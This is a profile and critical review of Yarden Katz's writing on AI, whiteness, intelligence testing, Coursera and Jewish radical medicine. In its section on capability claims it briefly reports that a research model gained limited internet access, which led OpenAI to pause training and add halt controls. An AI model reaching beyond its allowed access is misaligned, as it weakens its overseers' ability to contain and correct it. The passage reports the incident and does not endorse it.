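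Katz was a fellow at Berkman Klein when money arrived for one of these programmes, an AI ethics fund that the center ran jointly with the MIT Media Lab. Knight Foundation (2022), one of the funders, puts the money raised by 2017 at $26 million, slightly below the sum first announced. The other funders included the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In the book, Katz writes that Berkman Klein "reoriented itself" after a multi-million-dollar grant to study the "ethics and governance of AI" and that scholars there rebranded themselves as AI experts. The passage doesn't mention Katz's fellowship.

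The reformers describe their work differently. The initiative's stated aim was to develop and use AI "in a way which vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* describes the task as benefiting from AI systems while "ensuring that they do not exacerbate existing inequalities and biases". In a statement Katz quotes, AI Now said there was still a chance to "influence the design and use of these tools for good". None of these statements is a reply to Katz, but together they make the case for reform, which is that companies and governments already use these systems, and someone who faces a biased risk score next week can't wait for prisons to be abolished.

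Katz would answer that the funders decide which reforms can be considered. The book's main example is MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, which cost $1 billion. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment company Blackstone, gave $350 million of that and said he wanted to build "ethical AI". Katz writes that Blackstone has evicted tenants who couldn't pay its rising rents and has owned firms that build roads and ports in the Amazon. When MIT invited Henry Kissinger to speak at the college's opening celebrations in February 2019, about 300 people protested.

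This is good evidence that "ethical AI" can improve a donor's reputation. The further claim, that AI initiatives "sanction" evictions and land seizures, rests mostly on the same people and institutions being involved in both. Universities were acquiring land long before donors offered them money for AI ethics, and Katz gives no case of an eviction that depended on an AI centre.

### What AI has to do with whiteness

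Katz uses "whiteness" in the book's title to mean an ideology that upholds white supremacy, and stresses that this is different from skin colour. The idea comes from Robinson's account of a racial regime, a social order based on race that people keep patching together from law, science and art as it meets new challenges. Katz illustrates it with a grandfather from Algeria who told the authorities he was from "Oran, France". In Palestine in 1949, other Jews treated him as dark and inferior, and he in turn looked down on Moroccan and Yemeni Jews. His marriage to a blonde woman and his respected shop brought him closer to being white, but he never fully became white.

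Katz calls AI a "technology of whiteness" because he thinks it serves white supremacy, for example by helping to justify prisons and surveillance. He also thinks AI resembles whiteness, because both are "nebulous and hollow" and change to suit the powerful.

Only the first sense makes a claim about what AI does to people, and that claim needs evidence case by case. The second is an analogy that explains why criticism of one version of AI seldom damages the next. But many other labels, such as "national security", are also vague, flexible and useful to powerful people. The analogy would be more convincing if Katz showed something that AI shares with whiteness but not with these other labels.

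Psychologists have since studied the much more literal question of what race people attribute to AI. In November 2026 the news site PsyPost reported on studies in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* which found that people perceive AI as White. Katz is writing about whose interests AI serves and how its meaning shifts, and in the book he sets robots and cyborgs aside, saying that such imagery distracts from the politics. The studies therefore can't confirm his argument, which wouldn't change if people came to imagine AI as Black or as having no race.

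### Refusal, and the problem of adaptation

Katz thinks that repairing AI strengthens the institutions behind it, so the book ends by arguing for refusal. In an October 2020 interview with Roberto Sirvent for Black Agenda Report, Katz said that people should stop trying to "fix" AI, join existing struggles against the projects it promotes, and redirect its resources towards "repairing a damaged world". The idea draws on the anthropologist Audra Simpson, who has written about refusal as productive. Katz has deliberately left the details open. When DigiLabour asked how to challenge AI, Katz answered that this was for "committed collectives" to work out, and wondered whether computation should exist at all.

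Reviewers have liked the book. Laynor concedes that using Toni Morrison and Herman Melville to explain AI "might seem outlandish", but calls the result a much-needed challenge to the mystique of the label "AI". Jasmine Clark, a librarian at Temple University who reviewed it for *College & Research Libraries*, recognised the same problems in her own work as a Black woman in digital scholarship. She thought Katz's examples left "no room for confusion or vagueness" about terms such as white supremacy and imperialism. That is generous, because although the individual examples are clear, the terms cover missile defence, Google Scholar, police software and Harvard's farmland, and neither reviewer asks what the terms would exclude.

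Katz treats nearly every change in AI as an adaptation. The experts first talked about robots and jobs, then about ethics, then about bias. When critics said that "bias" was inadequate, the experts turned to "power". Katz counts this as adaptation too, along with their support for bans on facial recognition and their use of the word "abolition". If the theory is confirmed whether the experts agree or disagree with the activists, nothing they do could count against it.

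Part of the trouble is that "adaptation" covers two things. An institution may borrow its critics' language and carry on as before, or it may give up something it wanted to keep. A ban on facial recognition is a loss for the companies that sell it, and Katz's own account treats it as something activists won. Separating the two would make the theory testable. One could compare cities that audited police software for bias with similar cities that didn't, to see which were more likely to expand the software and which to abandon it. If audits often led to abandonment, Katz would be wrong about carceral-positive logic, at least for police software. The 2017 claim about relabelling is easier to check, by looking at whether the new AI laboratories were doing the old big-data work. It is hard to think of a result that Katz would have to accept as refuting the book's broadest thesis, that AI always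 bends to empire and capital.

### The capability claims in 2026

Katz's claims about what machines can do are much easier to test, and they have held up poorly. In 2017 Katz wrote that the systems then called AI "aren't in danger of approaching human thought". That was a fair description of Show and Tell, but Katz also doubted that the current vision of AI could ever be realised. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

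Katz argues in the book that AI researchers mistake abstract puzzle-solving for intelligence in general, and could reply that a proof about prime numbers is about as abstract as a puzzle can be. Such a proof doesn't show that a machine understands what is happening at a checkpoint. Even so, one can no longer call it a forgery to say that AI rivals human thought in mathematics, a large and difficult part of human thought.

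In the interview with DigiLabour, Katz also said that "algorithms are inert", since they can't jump out of a computer and put someone in prison, and that "computers can always be unplugged". The first claim still holds for a risk score, which does nothing until a judge reads it, but it poorly describes software that takes actions by itself. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes how it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The company could stop its computers, as Katz said. But it has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and now has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so unplugging a computer in time evidently takes some preparation.

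Many of Katz's political claims don't depend on whether AI works. The Pentagon paid for much of the early field, companies benefit when people blame an algorithm for a human decision, and a donor can improve their reputation by funding a capable technology as easily as a useless one. Katz wrote of AI in 2017 that "it's the pursuit alone that can be destructive". If anything, questions about who owns AI and whom it harms become more urgent when it works. While Katz was writing *Artificial Whiteness*, people warned that AI was a fad, but Katz correctly guessed that it would last.

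Other claims are weaker now. If AI can do people's jobs, unemployment is a problem governments have to deal with, and talk of it is no longer just a pretext, although cutting corporate taxes remains a political choice. The comparison with whiteness is also weaker, because Katz calls both hollow and AI is now more than a label. The meaning of refusal changes most. In 2020 it largely meant declining to manage something that Katz thought experts had talked into existence. Refusing AI in 2026 would mean persuading companies and governments to give up systems that work, and until they agreed, somebody would still have to contain those systems.

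## The Michigan years and the 2026 book L'Shleimut

Katz is an assistant professor of American culture and digital studies at the University of Michigan and a governing faculty member of its Digital Studies Institute. *DSI Announces New Faculty* doesn't list Katz among the institute's fall 2020 arrivals. Katz was teaching there by September 2022, when the socialist magazine *Monthly Review* published an essay by Katz connecting AI to the history of intelligence testing.

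### From Ellis Island to the SAT

In *Intelligence Under Racial Capitalism*, Katz (2022) argues that attempts to measure intelligence have always served empire and capital by ranking people's worth. In an early example, officials at Ellis Island used the French psychologist Alfred Binet's tests to turn migrants away. Howard Knox, a surgeon there, reported that they had expelled a seventeen-year-old girl for failing to give the date and recite the days of the week backwards. Knox also had migrants stack cubes to pick out those "incapable of consistent efficient work".

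Much of the essay is about statistics, because Katz thinks eugenicists built their aims into the field's methods. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, defined correlation to study how people inherit traits such as height. He introduced rank and median to place each person relative to the middle of a population. His disciple Karl Pearson reported a positive correlation between intelligence and head size. Charles Spearman developed factor analysis to support his theory that a "general intelligence" underlies people's results on different tests. Ronald Fisher calculated that segregating or sterilising the "feeble-minded" would cut the public expense and misery he blamed on them by over 17 percent.

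The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman adapted Binet's tests into an American IQ test in 1916 and hoped to set a minimum IQ for every profession. During the First World War, he and other psychologists devised tests that the army gave to 1.7 million soldiers. One question was why criminals are locked up. The correct answer was "to protect society", and a soldier who chose "to make them work" lost the point, though that choice reflects a political opinion rather than a failure of reasoning. In 1923, Carl Brigham of Princeton used the scores to rank national and racial groups, with England at the top and Black American draftees at the bottom, and called for tighter immigration laws. He later created the SAT, the admissions test that 2.2 million students took in 2020.

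The case is very strong up to this point because the testers stated their aims openly. For later decades, when they talked about merit and efficiency instead, Katz relies mostly on who gained and who lost. Test sales in the United States rose from under $7 million in 1955 to over $296 million in 1997, in 1998 dollars. In Chicago, over 85 percent of the students affected by school closures and related interventions between 2001 and 2012 were Black, compared with about 40 percent of all public school students. The Chicago figures show that a policy of using test scores to label schools as failures disproportionately harmed Black students. They don't show that anyone chose the tests to produce that result, although Katz's argument doesn't require it.

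Katz is more interested in people who resisted. In 2015 twelve Chicago parents went on hunger strike for 34 days and stopped the city from closing Dyett High School. They didn't ask for a less biased test, just as the activists in *Artificial Whiteness* wanted facial recognition banned rather than made more accurate. Katz also searches the testers' own records for uncooperative subjects. One boy in an orphanage answered "just as you have done" when the tester asked him what "justice" meant.

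### Coursera and the textbook student

AI enters the essay through Coursera, an online course company that two Stanford AI researchers, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, founded in 2012. Katz begins with *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, a widely used 2009 textbook that Koller wrote with Nir Friedman. Its running example is a professor who wants to infer a student's intelligence from evidence such as grades and SAT scores. Intelligence is either "low" or "high", and 70 percent of students are low. The SAT score depends only on intelligence: a high-intelligence student has an 80 percent chance of a high score, and a low-intelligence student has a 5 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a student with a high score is highly intelligent is

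(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87.

Katz thinks these assumptions repeat the eugenicists' belief in a worthy minority, a stupid majority and a test that can tell them apart. The 70 percent is poor evidence for this, since "low" and "high" are labels in a teaching example and Koller and Friedman had to pick some number. A better criticism is that the model leaves out everything else that affects a score. Suppose expensive tutoring raises a low-intelligence student's chance of a high score from 5 to 40 percent. For a tutored student with a high score, the probability of high intelligence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. A professor who trusted the textbook model would still estimate it at 0.87.

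According to Katz, Coursera applies the same logic to more than 58 million accounts. It uses test answers to estimate each user's skill and each test's difficulty, then combines the results to rank countries. Its 2021 *Global Skills Report* called Germany, Sweden and Austria "cutting edge" and Algeria, Brazil and Puerto Rico "lagging". The report recommended Latin America to American companies as a convenient place to outsource programming, and suggested that Africa aim for some of the 100 million manufacturing jobs China was expected to lose by 2030. Katz compares this with Brigham's ranking of nationalities.

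Unlike Terman, who believed that racial differences in intelligence could not be "wiped out by any scheme of mental culture", Coursera makes its money by selling courses, so it has a reason to tell people that they can learn. Katz concedes that the platforms don't appeal to heredity and calls their outlook "entrepreneurial imperialism", the idea that people and countries must keep retraining to suit American companies. That term fits the evidence much better than "eugenics" does. Katz can keep "eugenics" only by applying it to any institution that decides who profits, who lives and who dies, which would cover most governments and hospitals.

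The essay is more convincing on what governments did with Coursera during the pandemic. Costa Rica directed people who registered as unemployed to the platform instead of giving them financial support, and New York, South Carolina and Minnesota also sent unemployed workers to it. A course can teach people a skill, but it can't pay their rent while they learn or create a job for them.

Katz also argues that the format restricts what people can learn, because Coursera wants material in short pieces that allow quick, numerical measures of progress. In May 2021 a search for "Palestine" found only two relevant courses, one on modern Israel and one on the medieval Arabic world. However, both were history courses, so the format evidently doesn't rule the subject out. Which universities supply the courses may matter more.

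### Whether statistics can be separated from eugenics

Like Katz, other scholars strongly oppose testing. According to an article in The Psychologist, several have called for abandoning both standardised tests and the concept of intelligence.

Defenders of admissions tests usually reply that unequal scores reflect unequal schooling, and that scrapping the test doesn't make the schooling equal. A college without scores has to rely more on grades, essays and recommendations, and richer families can get help with those too. A high score may also be the only way for a gifted student at an obscure school to get noticed. With the textbook's numbers, a high score raises the estimate of that student from 30 to 87 percent. Katz reports that the number of American colleges without a test requirement reached a record in 2019, but gives no figures on whether poorer applicants fared better at those colleges.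 Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the essay whether dropping the SAT helps the people it is supposed to help.

Katz's broader criticism is of the statistical way of thinking. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould tried to refute the intelligence testers by showing that they had fudged their data and tested people unevenly. Katz admires parts of Gould's book but thinks Gould was fighting racial science on its own terms. Following the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, Katz argues that race persists because it is "politically useful", so better data won't get rid of it.

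That may explain why racial science survives, but it doesn't follow that its methods can only serve racism. Adding tutoring to the textbook model corrects its mistake with more statistics, and Bayes' rule dates from the eighteenth century, long before Galton. Katz's own evidence about Chicago compares two percentages, and the earlier study of NIH funding ranked scientists by income to expose inequality. According to the publication list in the University of Michigan profile *Yarden Katz*, Katz's second paper with Walter Fontana on probabilistic inference in biochemical circuits even came out in the same year as the essay.

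In the essay, Katz asks scientists to sift through their methods and decide "what—if anything—can be salvaged or repurposed", but offers no test for deciding. A method's origin would be a poor test, since Katz would then have to give up much of the NIH study.

### Midwives who disobeyed

In April 2023 Katz published *Passover and the Tradition of Shifra and Puah* in the magazine CounterPunch. The essay is a step towards *L'Shleimut* because Katz looks for Jewish healers who resisted, while the Monthly Review essay is mostly about the people who gave the tests.

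Shifra and Puah are the midwives in the Book of Exodus whom Pharaoh orders to kill newborn Hebrew boys. They deliver the babies safely and tell him that Hebrew women give birth too quickly for anyone to intervene. Katz thinks they are exploiting Pharaoh's belief that these women are like animals. The Hebrew phrase "midwives of the Hebrew women" doesn't make clear whether the two are Hebrews themselves. Katz likes the ambiguity because, if they are Egyptians, they have sided with people their own society considers inferior.

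Katz reads the Exodus story as one about racial capitalism, and cites Pharaoh's later order that the Israelites find their own straw but make as many bricks as before. His reading fits the exploitation well, but profit can't explain the whole policy. Killing the boys would deprive Pharaoh of future labourers, and his stated reason is fear of a revolt.

Katz then traces the midwives' example to Roza bas Yukel, a Jewish midwife in Groningen who began a register of births in 1794 with an introduction in Hebrew and Yiddish. She mentioned the birthing stool, as Exodus does, and prayed that her hands would harm neither mother nor child. Katz reads her words about giving birth to "a son or daughter" as a rejection of Pharaoh's order. An allusion to Exodus is plausible, but a midwife would need those words to record any birth, so they are weak evidence that she meant to be subversive.

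The evidence is much stronger for Miklos Nyiszli, a Jewish Hungarian doctor whom Josef Mengele forced to dissect the bodies of prisoners at Auschwitz. When the Nazis found an infectious disease in one of the camps there, they would kill everyone in that camp, so Nyiszli hid cases of typhoid fever behind false diagnoses. He wrote in his memoir that Mengele was "a race biologist and not a pathologist", and so was easy to fool. Other imprisoned doctors hid sick people in corners of the barracks and treated them there, because SS doctors checked everyone who went to the hospital.

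The CounterPunch essay also describes Anna Braude-Heller, who ran the children's hospital in the Warsaw Ghetto and belonged to the Bund, a Jewish socialist movement opposed to Zionism. Bernard Goldstein, a member of the underground, urged her to let comrades smuggle her out. She agreed to send her son and his family out but stayed with her patients, and she died in the ghetto in April 1943.

Refusal in these cases means disobeying an order while staying in the profession, whereas in *Artificial Whiteness* it involves declining to fix AI. The midwives go on delivering babies, and Nyiszli can mislead Mengele only because he is a trained pathologist. This suggests that medicine has something worth saving even under a murderous regime, and Katz's criticism of statistics hardly allows for anything similar in that field.

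### Wholeness against capitalist medicine

Wayne State University Press published Katz's *L'Shleimut: A Jewish Radical Tradition Against Capitalist Science and Medicine* on June 2, 2026, with illustrations by the physician and artist Anna Zeligowski. A grant paid for an open-access edition. The Hebrew title means "to wholeness". The University of Michigan's *DSI Faculty Member, Yarden Katz, Publishes L'Shleimut* explains wholeness as both repairing what is broken in the world and creating alternatives. The people in the book include anarchist midwives, radical herbalists, AIDS activists and socialist biologists. They worked within broader social movements, drew on Jewish traditions, and treated the body, health and ecology as interdependent.

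One of Katz's sources for the idea is Aaron Shmuel Lieberman, a nineteenth-century socialist who wanted wholeness for everyone and "a kingdom of labor, fraternity, and integrity". According to the Kirkus review of *L'Shleimut*, such radicals wanted to share resources evenly and make care available to all. Katz contrasts them with doctors and scientists who learn to look for causes of disease that they can isolate in a laboratory and, ideally, turn into patentable products. Katz thinks this training leaves them unable to see how daily life under capitalism makes certain people ill.

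Kirkus calls *L'Shleimut* a "sweeping argument that diseases are caused by capitalism itself". Taken literally, that would be false, since people had infections and cancers long before capitalism. A more modest version is easy to defend. A bacterium causes tuberculosis, but crowded housing and poor food affect who catches it and who dies. Researchers can identify the bacterium and find a drug that kills it without improving the housing.

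AIDS is a harder case for Katz's criticism of reductionism. Scientists isolated a virus and developed drugs that block its enzymes, which turned a fatal infection into one that people can live with for decades. Companies also patented the drugs and charged prices that many patients couldn't pay. Ownership caused that problem, and a less reductionist science wouldn't have solved it. Katz's earlier attack on entrepreneurial science, with its example of the UCLA cancer drug, is stronger because it concerns ownership.

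Kirkus Reviews judged the book "fascinating if not always persuasive" and thought the analysis weakened when Katz extended it into a critique of Israel as a threat to political health. The short review doesn't explain this objection. There is a historical reason to raise the subject, because the Bund, which Katz had praised in the Passover essay, opposed Zionism. Still, the history of Jewish anti-Zionism can't show that capitalist medicine and Israeli policy have the same cause.

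### Writing on Palestine, and on AI since 2020

Katz is an outspoken anti-Zionist who regards Israel as a settler-colonial state and describes its conduct in Palestine as genocide. In the Passover essay, Katz accuses Israel of practising eugenics in Gaza and likens its tactics to those of the Nazis. Katz's publications listed by the University of Michigan include articles for the website Mondoweiss, a translation of Yuval Abraham's eyewitness account of home demolitions in Sur Baher, and a 2025 preprint that uses network analysis to study American nonprofits and Zionism. In June and July 2026, Katz and Stephen M. Ward wrote two articles about the University of Michigan and Palestine activists, one of them about the prosecution of a group known as the "Michigan 8".

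Some of this writing overlaps with the work on technology. In 2021 Katz published articles on Microsoft's investment in Israeli settler-colonialism and on Google's part in it. In May 2025 Katz and Justin Podur published "The Genocide in Palestine Is Powered by Zionism, Not 'AI'". The quotation marks around "AI" and the emphasis on Zionism are consistent with *Artificial Whiteness*, in which Katz objects to blaming algorithms for people's decisions. Katz lists Japanese and Portuguese translations of that book in *Publications*.

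The Monthly Review essay is Katz's most substantial published argument about AI since the 2020 book. It deals with Bayesian models and course rankings, and the magazine accepted it in fall 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. None of the titles on the university's list, which runs to July 2026, mentions large language models.
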